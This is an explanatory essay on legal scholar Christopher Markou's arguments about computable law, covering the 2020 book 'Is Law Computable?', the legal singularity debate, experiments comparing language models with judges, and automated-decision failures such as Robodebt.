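# Christopher Markou on computable law and the limits of AI in legal systems

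## Who is Christopher Markou, and what does he mean by computable law?

Computable law is the idea that a computer procedure could take in rules and facts and output a decision on a legal question. Some laws seem well suited to this. To apply a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, a machine only has to compare a measured speed with the limit. A duty to drive "reasonably" is harder to apply this way, because someone has to decide what is reasonable on a particular road in particular weather, and two careful judges may disagree. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the room that legal words leave for dispute about new cases.

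Christopher Markou, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, has spent more than a decade studying how much of law consists of clear rules, like the speed limit, and what would happen to the rest if governments handed it to machines. In *Dr Christopher Markou*, a research statement for Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), he grants that computers can now encode knowledge that people once carried only in their heads, much as the Jacquard loom mechanised the craft of silk weavers. He writes that if law were only an elaborate series of rules, perhaps much of it could be encoded too, but he suspects that it is more than that. He also asks whether there are decisions that nobody should entrust to a computer, which is a separate question from whether a computer could make them.

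In 2020 Markou argued mainly that machine learning cannot do what legal reasoning does. By June 2026, in the working paper *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026), he held that a fully computational system would no longer be law even if it delivered everything its supporters promise.

Markou studied at Toronto and then took a law degree at Manchester. According to Aston University's profile page, *Christopher Markou*, he began a doctorate at Cambridge in October 2014 and finished it in August 2018, with a thesis on law and artificial intelligence under the Cambridge law professor Simon Deakin. While still a student he wrote for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. The University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'Christopher Markou'* includes two pieces from spring 2017, one on crimes committed by robots and one on Neuralink, a company that wants to connect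 brains to computers. By the time he and Deakin were preparing their book, he was a Leverhulme Early Career Fellow and a lecturer at the Cambridge law faculty. *Dr Christopher Markou*, the Trust & Technology Initiative's biography from that period, and a speaker's note from McGill University also list him as director of a master's programme in AI, law and society at King's College London. Aston lists him as open to new doctoral students but gives no job title or dates. The 2026 paper lists his affiliations as Nottingham's law school and the Centre for Business Research in Cambridge.

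### The 2020 book

The book *Is Law Computable?* grew out of a one-day conference that Markou hosted at Jesus College, Cambridge, on 13 December 2019. Legal academics met scientists, policy makers and people from LegalTech, the industry that sells software for legal work. In the Trust & Technology Initiative's *Lex Ex Machina*, Markou explains that he wanted the meeting because debate about algorithms in the courts had focused on bias and transparency and neglected whether anyone should be building such systems. Hart Publishing released the book in November 2020. In the abstract, Markou and Deakin (2020) say that it "pushes back against the more uncritical accounts of AI in law". The book openly takes a side and does not offer the best case for computable law.

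The contributors take different positions. Mireille Hildebrandt distinguishes law written in text from rules that execute themselves as code. Jennifer Cobbe argues that legal AI would entrench inequalities that the law already protects. Roger Brownsword, the least hostile of them, wants to rethink the rule of law so that it governs technological control. Sylvie Delacroix fears that people who leave moral choices to machines will lose the habit of revising those choices. Lyria Bennett Moses expects uneven progress, with no single moment at which law becomes computable. Other chapters discuss democracy, copyright and the punishment of AI systems. Markou and Deakin make their main argument in the second chapter, *Ex Machina Lex* (2020), and Markou and Lily Hands wrote the final chapter, on whether a computer should assess a person's mental capacity.

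In *Review of Simon Deakin and Christopher Markou (eds), 'Is Law Computable'*, Keenan (2022) sorts the chapters into two approaches. Some authors ask the theoretical question of whether AI can simulate or replace legal reasoning, and others address the practical problems that data-driven technology already causes for the legal system. Simulating legal reasoning differs from replacing it, because a program could closely imitate a judge's opinions without having any claim to a judge's authority. Much of the argument over Markou's work is about how much that difference matters.

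Law librarians welcomed the book warmly. Tim Knight, in a *Book Review* for the Canadian Law Library Review, said it offered a "much-needed critical analysis and reality check" and recommended the chapter on mental capacity to readers with time for only one.

Geoffrey Samuel, a legal theorist at the University of Kent, was more critical in *Is Legal Knowledge Regressing (Thanks to AI)?* (2023). He admired Cobbe's chapter but thought that Markou and Deakin's second chapter ended weakly. They say there that machine learning would have to translate legal categories into mathematical functions, and conclude that no such translation can be complete. Samuel objects that this begs the question, and he is right about that passage, because saying what a machine would have to do doesn't show that it can't do it. He also thought it extraordinary that the book neglects metaphor and imagination. His example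 is *Hall v Lorimer*, a 1992 English case about whether a man was self-employed, in which the judge refused to run through a checklist and spoke of painting "a picture from the accumulation of detail". The judge added that the details vary in weight from one situation to another. The case is a better argument against checklists than against machine learning, which also weighs many details together and can let the weight of one depend on the rest.

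### From Leibniz to machine learning

Much of the book's case rests on history. In the opening chapter, *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, Deakin and Markou (2020) present computable law as an old ambition that returns after each refutation. They begin with Thomas Hobbes, who held that to reason is to add and subtract, and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), who tried to turn that idea into a working method.

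Leibniz proposed giving each basic concept a prime number. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human being", a rational animal, is 6, and anyone can confirm that humans are animals by dividing 6 by 2. Once all human thought was encoded this way, two people in a dispute could say "let us calculate" and see who was right, instead of arguing. Leibniz thought a few well-chosen men could finish the job in five years. He was particularly interested in law, and in 1669 he tried his method on Roman law. By Deakin and Markou's account, he hoped to make lawyers' reasoning more precise and, if possible, predictable, without forcing a single scientific model on them.

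Samuel objects that the story starts too late. Continental jurists were already describing legal principles as axioms in the early sixteenth century, drawing them from a collection of maxims at the end of the Digest, Justinian's compilation of Roman law. In the first of these maxims, the jurist Paul warns that lawyers make rules from the existing law rather than deriving the law from rules. So the doubt about rules is roughly as old as the material later jurists tried to build into a system of rules. Samuel regrets that the book does not properly address whether AI research is returning legal thought to a stage it had outgrown.

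In the United States, Christopher Columbus Langdell, dean of Harvard Law School, took up the same ambition. In his 1871 casebook on contracts, he treated law as a science built on a limited number of principles. Leibniz took his principles from existing law and natural law, while Langdell thought scholars should extract them from reported court decisions, as a naturalist works from specimens. He thought they could then predict how contract disputes would end.

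Oliver Wendell Holmes, who lectured at Harvard while Langdell was dean, spent years attacking this view. "The life of the law has not been logic: it has been experience," he wrote in 1881. In an 1897 article, "The Path of the Law", he asked readers to look at law through the eyes of a "bad man" who has no morals and cares only about staying out of jail and not paying damages. Such a man has no use for axioms and wants to predict what the courts will do to him. The American legal realists built on Holmes. Roscoe Pound mocked judges who applied precedents by formula, whatever the consequences, and called this "mechanical jurisprudence". The philosopher John Dewey was more measured. He argued in 1924 that how much certainty the law can offer is a matter of fact, and that it can offer much more where business follows old customs than where people keep inventing new ways to deal with one another.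 Dewey's version is the most useful for the argument about computers because it allows some fields of law to be far more computable than others, and the same field to become less so when the world changes.

Computer scientists took up the project in the second half of the twentieth century. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had proposed to store human knowledge about a subject as statements in logic and let a program draw inferences from them. Legal expert systems, the programs that brought this approach to law in the 1970s and 1980s, applied hand-written legal rules to facts the user entered. Their builders had to put legislation into a form the machine could read, write software to interpret it, and find legal experts to spell out the rules. Similar programs seemed to work in medicine, and many people assumed law would be easier.

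It was not, and Deakin and Markou give several reasons. The technology was limited, and the builders badly underestimated the complexity of what they were formalising. They had also decided in advance that a law's social setting and purpose had no bearing on its meaning. Much of what a good lawyer knows is also tacit. She can tell a strong case from a weak one without being able to write down how. Markou and Hands, whom Samuel quotes on this, borrow an observation from Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, two writers on expert systems. An expert who has to state the rules falls back to the level of a beginner and recites rules he remembers but no longer uses.

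Terms with open texture, such as "reasonable", are hard to turn into code. Suppose a program contains the rule "if the notice was reasonable, the dismissal stands". It can ask the user whether the notice was reasonable, which leaves the hard part to a human. Or its builders can define reasonable notice as, say, four weeks, which works until a case arises that the definition doesn't fit. Bennett Moses points out in her chapter that the statutes easiest to turn into code are those that contain a calculation or a simple decision rule. These are the statutes most like the speed limit.

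Machine learning offered a way around this. Developers build a program by adjusting its parameters on many examples instead of writing its rules by hand, so nobody has to define reasonable notice. They collect thousands of decided disputes, let the program guess the outcomes, and adjust it after its errors until its guesses come close to what the judges decided. Whatever the judges knew but could not put into words may show up in the pattern of their decisions.

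Deakin and Markou mistakenly list the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov among the successes of the neural-network methods that displaced logic. Deep Blue won in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of possible moves and scoring the positions with a function that its engineers had largely built by hand, so it is closer to the older tradition. AlphaGo, the Go program they also mention, is a sound example of neural-network methods.

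A larger difficulty is their claim that the new LegalTech still rests on a "Leibnizian-Langdellian assumption" that law has a pure essence for mathematics to capture. A program that forecasts rulings from past cases needs no axioms, and what it does is close to what Holmes's bad man wanted from his lawyer. They are more convincing about how people use such a program. They concede that applying a rule to facts is in a sense algorithmic, but in court a phrase like "reasonableness" or "good faith" takes its meaning from the interaction between the general clause, the narrower concepts under it and the facts of each dispute. A company that sells its own reading of a contract term as the definitive one stops that interaction. They also argue that, because computers work in binary, every legal problem would need a right-or-wrong answer in binary logic. That doesn't follow, because bits can encode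 a probability, or ten pages of reasons for and against, as well as they can a verdict.

### The legal singularity and the AI judge

The book's main target is the latest form of the old ambition, which comes from Benjamin Alarie, a legal scholar who also runs a LegalTech business. In a 2016 article whose title begins with Holmes's "The Path of the Law", Alarie predicted that throughout the century the world would produce more data and machines would get better at drawing inferences from it. He expected these trends to culminate in a "legal singularity", a legal system in which computation has removed practically all legal uncertainty. People might still disagree about what happened, but "disputes over the legal significance of agreed facts will be rare", because the legal consequences will be clear once a court has found the facts. Alarie calls such a system "functionally complete", meaning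 that every legal question has an immediate answer when the facts are agreed. He also expected it to be "beyond the complete understanding of any person".

Deakin and Markou's chapter is not as clear as it should be about how much machine intelligence this requires. Early on they say that Alarie does not treat human-level general AI as a necessary condition. Later they describe his singularity as the product of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more capable machines until humans can no longer control them. The first reading is harder to argue against because it requires only better prediction, so doubting that superintelligence will ever arrive is not enough to refute it.

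Deakin and Markou group three other writers with Alarie, though not all of them are as keen on the idea as that grouping suggests. The physicist Max Tegmark describes the legal process as a computation that turns evidence and laws into a decision, and imagines "robojudges" free of bias and fatigue. In the passage they quote, though, he attributes the dream to "some scholars". Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, wrote in 2008 that if judges only applied clear rules to facts found without bias, they would be well on the way to being replaced by software. "I do not know why originalists and other legalists are not AI enthusiasts," he added. Deakin and Markou take this as cautious sympathy, but it reads at least as easily as teasing colleagues who claimed only to apply rules.

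In "Chief Justice Robots" (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh seriously proposes a legal version of the Turing test, in which an AI judge is good enough if its written opinions are persuasive enough. If a system "reliably yields opinions that we view as sound", he argues, people should accept it without insisting that it reach those opinions in any particular way. He compares this to medicine, where patients want a reliable diagnosis whether or not the diagnostician counts as intelligent.

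Deakin and Markou reply to Volokh in two ways. The first reply, from Giovanni Sartor and Karl Branting, writing in 1998, is that judges have to find acceptable solutions in exactly those cases where the facts, the rules or the fit between them are in dispute, and that no simple rule-following or pattern-matching program can model this. This objection holds only as long as programs do badly on disputed cases. The second comes from Hildebrandt, who warns against mistaking a simulation of legal judgment for the judgment itself. A court's decision exercises power over someone, and on this view it is legitimate only if that person can contest the reading of the law behind it, through a procedure that people accept. Even a very good program would not meet that condition just by writing a persuasive opinion.

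## Can machine learning do what a judge does?

Besides making a decision that carries authority, a judge has to work out what the law means for the dispute at hand. Markou and Deakin argue that machine learning cannot do this. Their arguments draw on the nature of computation, the circular way law makes its own categories, and the way law evolves.

### Yes-or-no answers

The argument from computation, that binary machines need right-or-wrong answers, is the weakest. In their opening chapter, Deakin and Markou also write that LegalTech treats law as "Turing complete" and legal problems as decidable. These terms come from the theory of computation, and neither adds much to the argument. A machine or language is Turing complete if it can run any program, but a system for sorting legal claims could be far simpler. A problem is decidable if some procedure gives the correct yes or no for every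 input in a finite time. The best-known undecidable problem is telling, for any program, whether it will ever stop running. Nobody has shown that judging whether a dismissal was fair is a problem of that kind, and Deakin and Markou don't claim to have done so, since they allow that some legal problems may be computable.

Courts also give yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether a defendant is liable, so giving two-way answers doesn't in itself rule out machines as judges. Samuel points out that Roman jurists analysed facts by framing either/or choices, which he calls an early form of algorithmic reasoning. Markou himself now builds on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought law sorts everything it deals with into legal and illegal.

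A program can also work through the arguments before reaching a verdict. Janeček and Sartor (2026), in *Legal interpretation and AI*, describe research that represents interpretive arguments and how they affect one another, and then assesses which claims are acceptable. Suppose a company says that a worker is a contractor because her contract lets her send a substitute. She replies that nobody ever sends one, so the clause is a sham. The company then produces records of substitutes working every week. The records defeat her reply, and the company's first argument stands again until someone challenges the records. A computer can keep track of all this in binary.

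A better objection is that a procedure can give the correct answer only if there is one. When careful judges disagree about what is reasonable, it isn't obvious what the computer should compute.

### One delivery rider

In *Ex Machina Lex*, Markou and Deakin work through the question of whether someone is an employee or an independent contractor, which supporters of computable law particularly want to automate. Take a rider who delivers meals by bicycle for an app company. She would have a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday if she were an employee, but not if she were a genuine contractor. Her contract lets her send a substitute, and she chooses her hours and owns her bicycle, but the company sets the price of each delivery.

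To build a simple classifier, developers turn several hundred past rulings into lists of such features, each with the outcome the court reached. Training gives every feature a weight. In an invented example, the rider's right to send a substitute adds 2.0 to the score for contractor status, choosing her hours adds 0.9 and owning the bicycle adds 0.3. The company's control over prices subtracts 1.2, and the program subtracts a constant of 0.4. Her total score, z, is 1.6. The formula 1/(1 + e^−z) turns this into a probability of 83 per cent, so the program classes her as a contractor. The main advantage over the expert systems of the 1980s is that nobody has to define "employee".

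The UK's tax authority, HMRC, still prefers the older method. Since 2017 it has offered an online tool called Check Employment Status for Tax, which it revised in 2019 and 2025. The user answers set questions about substitutes, control and financial risk. The tool applies hand-written rules to the answers and classes the work as employment or self-employment for tax purposes, or gives no determination. HMRC promises to stand by the result if the answers were accurate. That condition matters, since the Department for Work and Pensions used the tool and still faced a bill of about £88 million for contractors whose status it had got wrong. To answer a question about a right to send a substitute, a user has to know whether the right is real, which is often what a court would have to decide. Because the tool is an expert system, its record is only weak evidence about machine learning.

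### Where the right answers come from

Developers check a model against "ground truth", the answers they already know to be correct. A weather forecast, for example, can be checked against whether it rained. Markou uses this term to restate the chapter's argument that law has no ground truth outside itself, because the process that applies legal categories also makes them. A blood test can show that the rider is anaemic, but examining her working day, however thoroughly, can't show in the same way that she is an employee. She is an employee if the law counts her as one, and if a court rules that it does, the ruling becomes part of the law for the next rider.

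This does not prevent prediction, because past rulings are on record and a developer can train a model on them whether or not they were wise. Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie, whose 2023 book *The Legal Singularity* develops Alarie's earlier prediction, report accuracy above 90 per cent for their models of the economic substance doctrine. US courts use this doctrine to disregard transactions that have no real purpose apart from saving tax. It is a good test because it is a vague standard rather than a precise rule like a speed limit. To judge the models' accuracy, one would also need to know how often the government wins such cases, since the models should do better than always predicting the usual winner.

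A second complication is that case prediction usually works by correlating a judgment's description of the facts with its outcome, as Deakin and Shuku (2026) explain in *Exploring Computational Approaches to Law*. The judge writes both. Unlike a lawyer advising the rider, the model therefore starts with facts that someone who knows the result has already picked out as the ones that matter.

The circularity becomes serious when the model replaces the court it was trained to predict. If a government abolished its employment tribunals and let the classifier decide cases, the classifier's decisions would become the next year's training data. Its error rate would then fall towards zero, but the rate would be meaningless because the classifier would be tested against its own decisions.

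But human judges have no outside ground truth either. US Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson remarked in 1953 that his court was infallible only because it was final. So the argument shows that a legal system needs someone with the power to declare past answers wrong, not that judges are better than machines at finding the right ones. A good prediction score doesn't confer that power. The need for someone who holds it also strengthens Markou and Deakin's political point. They trace the line between employee and contractor to economic and political choices, and warn that automatic classification would hide those choices. If the rider loses her holiday pay because a model gives one feature a weight of 2.0, she will struggle to find anyone who chose that number.

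### Correcting the law and changing it

Deakin and Markou (2022), in *Evolutionary Interpretation*, instead describe law as adapting to society through variation, selection and retention. New disputes bring new facts and new readings of the rules. Courts accept some readings and reject others, and precedent preserves the accepted ones. They argue that machine learning is a version of the same process because it too improves by correcting errors.

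They have backpropagation in mind. Suppose a neural network gives our rider an 83 per cent chance of being a contractor and the court rules that she is an employee. The training program measures the error, works backwards through the network's layers to calculate how much each weight contributed, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of corrections, the network's predictions come close to the rulings. Deakin and Markou compare this to appeals and repeated litigation, which correct the errors of lower courts.

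Courts also do what the authors call forward-propagation. (In machine learning the term means only running an input through a network.) A court extends an existing precedent to facts that nobody had in mind, and may change the law by applying it. Samuel thinks the authors neglect how much such reasoning owes to imagination, but he gives an example that supports their point. Roman jurists concluded that a town ought to be able to sue someone who took public property. This in effect made the town a legal person, though no one had set out to do so. Samuel wonders whether a machine would have developed Roman law in the same way.

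In *Autoclenz v Belcher* (2011), which bears directly on the rider, the UK Supreme Court considered car valeters whose contracts called them self-employed and let them send substitutes. The court relied on what the parties had really agreed rather than on the written terms, and held that the valeters were employees. In 2021, in a case about Uber drivers, it went further and said that courts should start from the purpose of the employment statutes rather than from the written contract. In 2023 it held that Deliveroo riders were outside the employment relationship that trade union rights require, largely because their right to send a substitute was genuine.

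If the rider's substitution clause exists only on paper, its weight in the classifier should now be zero. That would lower her score from 1.6 to −0.4, and the probability that she is a contractor from 83 to 40 per cent. But ordinary retraining won't do this, because *Autoclenz* is one ruling among several hundred and adding it to the training data changes the weight only a little. Markou quotes the computer scientist Reuben Binns, who says that fresh data "adds to, but does not overrule the model globally", whereas a new precedent can supersede the old ones outright. A worse problem is that the classifier's developers recorded only whether a contract allowed substitutes, and the court now asks whether anyone sends them. Retraining can't supply that missing information.

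Companies can exploit the delay. Mireille Hildebrandt argues in her chapter that a prediction changes the behaviour it predicts, and that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A firm that knows how much a substitution clause helps it will put one in every contract.

All this is a sound objection to a classifier with fixed features, but it is much less convincing against a language model. A language model can read *Autoclenz* in full, along with the rider's contract and six months of delivery records, and apply the new test without retraining. A lawyer can tell it that the Supreme Court outranks a tribunal. In *Ex Machina Lex*, Markou and Deakin cite psychologists' findings that seven-month-old children can learn a language rule from a few examples in under two minutes. That was a fair contrast with machine learning in 2020, but today's models also pick up a rule from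 a handful of examples in the prompt.

The authors' claim has become firmer over the same years. In 2022 they wrote that machine learning was "unlikely" to capture forward-looking reasoning well. By 2026 Markou was calling the gap "not a technical lag but a difference of operation". He is right that learning to predict old outcomes does not by itself enable a model to extend the law. But a model might gain that ability in some other way, and he needs a further argument to rule that out.

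Deakin's own work with Linda Shuku makes the evolutionary argument harder to use against machines. It uses computation to study legal change, a use that he and Markou both accept. Deakin and Shuku studied disputes under the English and Welsh poor law between the 1690s and the 1830s. A servant who was hired for a year and served it gained a "settlement", a right to poor relief in that parish. Parishes that did not want to pay went to the Court of King's Bench to argue over what counted as a year's hiring, so these cases are distant precursors of the rider's.

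Early judges generously inferred yearly contracts from a year's work and overlooked absences through illness. In the 1780s they began to treat weekly or monthly wages as a sign that the hiring was for less than a year. Deakin and Shuku turned the judgments into machine-readable text, tracked "liberal" and "restrictive" language over time, and used a regression to compare it with economic conditions. Restrictive language became more common towards the end of the period and was associated with recession and hardship. This correlation can't show why any particular judge ruled as he did. Still, if the change followed a pattern, a program given the price of bread as well as the case reports might have predicted some of it.

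Deakin and Shuku also discuss a model by the economist George Priest, in which law improves even if judges decide at random. People challenge costly rules in court more often than acceptable ones, so the costly rules eventually disappear. Deakin and Shuku don't believe that judges decide at random, but they accept that the source of variation isn't critical to an evolutionary process and could even be copying errors. If so, law could keep evolving under fairly unimaginative judges, as long as people could still bring cases and appeal. A machine might also supply variation, unless every court used the same one.

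### Language models on the bench

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) offers a more direct comparison. It tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, on a war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal came in four versions, with a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant and a lower court decision that either followed precedent or departed from it. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy for the defendant did not, and the same had been true of law students. The federal judges were swayed by sympathy rather than precedent, and rewording the prompt did not make the model decide like them.

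At his university's Ryerson Lecture in April 2026, Posner described a later experiment on choice of law, the question of which jurisdiction's rules govern a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and no mistakes.

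These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that machines can't apply law to facts, and almost as hard to reconcile with the hope that they would judge as people do. Posner doubts that consistency is enough. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked. He thinks that models learn the "official story" from published opinions and miss the motives and pressures behind the decisions. Whether that counts against the model depends on what one thinks of the judges. If human judges favour a likeable defendant, an equally guilty but less likeable one has reason to prefer GPT-4o. The human sample in the war crimes comparison is also small, with about eight judges for each version.

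Neither experiment tests forward-propagation. A judge who bends a rule for one sympathetic defendant has not extended a precedent, and a choice-of-law problem with a known correct answer doesn't require extending one. A fairer test would have judges and models write opinions on a case like *Autoclenz* that no court had yet decided, then ask experienced lawyers which opinions they would follow, without telling them who wrote each one. That would be close to Volokh's test of persuasiveness.

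Sentencing shows why even this would not settle everything. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence. This is sensible, but it means that a program that always gave the average would score perfectly, while a judge with an excellent reason to depart from it would look inaccurate. This is the circularity problem in practice, since the researchers had to get their right answer from the people the models might replace.

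### New ideas without a proof checker

The general suspicion behind the evolutionary argument, that a system trained on the past can only rearrange it, is no longer tenable. Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof contains a completely new construction. If a model can produce that, it is difficult to see why it could never propose giving a town the right to sue.

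But the proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step, so it would have been valid even if Moshkovitz had disliked it. Law has no equivalent program. Software can confirm that an opinion cites real cases and doesn't contradict itself, but some opinions for the rider and some for the company would pass those checks. A new reading of "employee" succeeds when higher courts leave it standing, later courts follow it and Parliament doesn't reverse it. A language model could write an opinion that extends *Autoclenz* to some future form of work, and it might be better than anything a judge would have written. The rider still couldn't use it to collect her holiday pay until a body with the authority to decide her case adopted it.

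## Would a legal system without uncertainty still be law?

A legislature could supply that authority by passing a statute that made a computer's classification of delivery riders binding. If the computer was good enough, every rider would know how the law classified her before her first shift. In *The Legal Singularity*, Aidid and Alarie (2023) argue for a similar future, in which AI makes law functionally complete. In a 2026 paper replying to their book, Markou denies that such a system would still be law.

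### The case for certainty

Aidid and Alarie start with the people who lose when the law is unclear. In EY's podcast interview *Revolutionizing law with AI* (2024), Alarie argues that inaccessible law lets powerful, well-advised parties exploit their position, and that the advantages they win help them win again. A delivery company can pay for advice on its substitution clause, while the rider has to guess. Aidid repeats a remark that Abraham Lincoln, as a lawyer, could use only as many books as his horse could carry, and thinks a small legal aid office without expensive subscriptions is still in that position.

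Aidid thinks a complicated economy needs complicated rules, and that the aim should be to make those rules easy to know rather than simple. Aidid and Alarie use "universal legal literacy" for a state in which everyone can know and understand the law in advance. One way to make rules easier to know is the "microdirective", which Alschner (2024), in *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers*, illustrates with a speed limit that depends on the driver's own experience. The driver would read a number off her dashboard instead of judging what speed is reasonable in the rain. Where no rule covers a situation, Alarie proposes to model how judges have filled gaps in the past and ask what an astute judge would do.

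Alarie and Aidid are more cautious about the near future. Alarie, whose company Blue J sells tax research to more than 5,000 organisations, told EY that experts paired with models are probably the best predictors for now. Aidid wants to keep the courts free for difficult disputes. But according to Alschner, they also speculate about a network of people and automated systems that would make millions of decisions and replace today's judiciary. Markou's argument is about that end state, and it applies much less to a lawyer who uses AI to find cases.

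Markou describes in some detail a chapter of Aidid and Alarie's book that replies to critics. They place the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, Hildebrandt, Cobbe, and Deakin and Markou in a group that supposedly believes legal reasoning has an essence no computer can reproduce. Aidid and Alarie answer that this view defends complexity for its own sake and casts lawyers as an elite who decipher the law for everyone else. Deakin and Markou had described legal reasoning as a kind of experimentation, and Aidid and Alarie reply that the experiment is on someone's "life, liberty or property". They also cite studies of how US federal courts decide whether workers are employees, which they read as evidence of predictable injustice, particularly to women and people of colour. They add that computational law, like any other legal reasoning, is built from established rules and established facts.

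The other critic, Robert Weber, accepts in his 2020 article *Will the “Legal Singularity” Hollow Out Law’s Normative Core* that the singularity would make the legal system more efficient in a narrow sense. But he fears for two principles, that people can predict what the law will do to them, which restrains arbitrary government, and that the law addresses everyone alike. Aidid and Alarie reply that citizens, jurors and even lawyers already struggle to say what the law is, so the predictability he wants to protect has never existed. On the second principle, they note that standards of care and tax rules already vary with the person.

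The charge of elitism is a good one. Anyone who defends legal uncertainty should be able to explain how the rider benefits from it.

Alschner, who likes the book, finds a gap in the programme. Lawyers offer "soft" predictability, a best guess at what a court will do, while the singularity requires "hard" predictability, or certainty. Machine learning only improves the guesses, and someone still has to make them binding no matter how good they get. This supports Markou's argument, because it means functional completeness would come from a change in who decides as well as from better prediction.

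### How Luhmann thinks law works

Markou agrees that legal systems are slow and expensive, and that the harm falls mostly on those least able to bear it. He also accepts that a future system might be perfectly calibrated, transparent and well aligned with what people want. But he thinks even that system would be "engineered autopoiesis", his term for a system that keeps law's vocabulary but replaces its workings with automated control.

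The term adapts Niklas Luhmann's idea of autopoiesis, that law keeps producing itself out of its own communications. A judgment counts as law because it connects to earlier statutes and judgments, and later judgments will connect to it. Law's code, in Luhmann's terms, is the distinction between legal and illegal, which is too abstract to decide anything by itself. Judges need doctrines, statutes and rules of evidence to apply it. Luhmann calls these programmes, though they have nothing to do with software. Lawyers and judges revise the programmes while using them, as the Supreme Court did in *Autoclenz*.

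Luhmann also distinguishes two kinds of expectation. People revise a cognitive expectation when it proves wrong, as a forecaster does when she expects sun and gets rain. They keep a normative expectation even after someone breaches it. A woman whose bicycle is stolen still expects people not to steal, and the courts back her. Law consists largely of normative expectations, but it must also be able to change them deliberately. Markou thinks law can both maintain and change them only because people have time between an event and a final decision to give reasons, argue over meanings and appeal. He calls this structured friction. Markou says these delays are the form that law takes, so a designer who removes them removes the law. His claim goes further than the usual defence of such delays, which is that they are worth accepting for the sake of legitimacy.

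He then argues that a system which continuously updates its directives from data turns normative expectations into cognitive ones. This is only partly convincing, because a computer can update the speed limit every minute while keeping the rule against theft unchanged for a century. Even the changing speed limit would serve some fixed aim, such as a particular trade-off between deaths and delays. But a driver who sees only the number on her dashboard may never learn what the trade-off was or who chose it.

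### Four mechanisms and three places

Markou thinks the replacement is already under way, through four mechanisms. One, which he calls upstream selectivity, is that software sorts people into categories before anyone can make a legal argument about them. Another, interface-mediated coupling, is that forms, scores and data formats determine what a person can tell the system.

A case from Arkansas, which Aidid describes to EY, illustrates both. The state transferred decisions about home care from officials to an algorithmic questionnaire. One question was whether the applicant had foot pain, which was treated as a sign of trouble moving about. An amputee could truthfully answer no, and the answer would count against her. Aidid concludes that nurses and care workers should help to design such tools. Markou responds to proposals of this kind that "a well-designed migration is still a migration".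 A nurse would surely have caught the problem with the foot question, but no designer foresees every applicant. Applicants whom the form doesn't fit will still need someone with the power to set it aside.

In anticipatory observation, the third mechanism, predictions determine what people do before any court decides. The rider, told that she has a 17 per cent chance of winning, may never sue, and then no judge hears the argument that might have changed the law. Markou acknowledges that lawyers have always given discouraging advice. But they don't all give the same advice, and a stubborn client can find another lawyer.

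In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a sentencing judge consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The defendant could not see how the program weighed its factors because the company treated this as a trade secret. The court required warnings about the score's limits and held that it must not determine the sentence. Markou argues that even an advisory score changes the judge's job, because she now has to justify departing from it and can defend a sentence by showing that it fits the statistics instead of by relying on law and fact. Aidid argues that racial bias in such scores reflects a racist history, which society has to put right at its source. This doesn't answer Markou's objection, which applies even to a fair score. However, Markou gives no figures on how much scores change sentences, so the size of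 the effect remains unclear.

The last mechanism is temporal compression. A platform such as a social network can detect a forbidden post, classify it and suspend the account in a single automatic process, and appeals usually go through the same system. Markou regards platforms as a preview of the singularity because they already work without most of the duties that bind public bodies, such as giving reasons and submitting to judicial review. Aidid and Alarie could keep those duties, but each one would bring back some of the delay and doubt they hope to remove.

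European judges have shown that law can do more to control how automated decisions are made than Markou sometimes allows. He writes that the legal system remains "structurally unable to challenge the conditions of decision". Yet in 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis of SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to flag people for possible benefit fraud, largely because nobody could adequately check how it worked. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if a lender relies on it heavily. Markou mentions both cases in passing as signs that judges have noticed the problem, but they are also signs that judges can act on it.

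### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the largest of the failures Markou names. From 2015 the government used it to recover supposed overpayments from people on benefits. It relied on "income averaging", in which officials took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, although their entitlement depended on what they had earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting that she is earning nothing. Averaging divides her A$13,000 by 26 and shows A$500 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden income the whole time she was on benefits. If each dollar above A$100 a fortnight cuts the benefit by 50 cents (an invented rule, simpler than the real ones), the scheme calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight and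 bills her A$2,600, although she owes nothing. The average would be exactly right for a man with the same annual total who earned A$500 every fortnight.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme delivered its report in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations. *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, a Mortgage Business news report on the findings, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion against more than 400,000 people. *Accountability and justice*, an earlier paper calling for the inquiry, estimates the same total for about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. Some 381,000 of them faced demands, often from private debt collectors, to repay a total of almost A$752 million.

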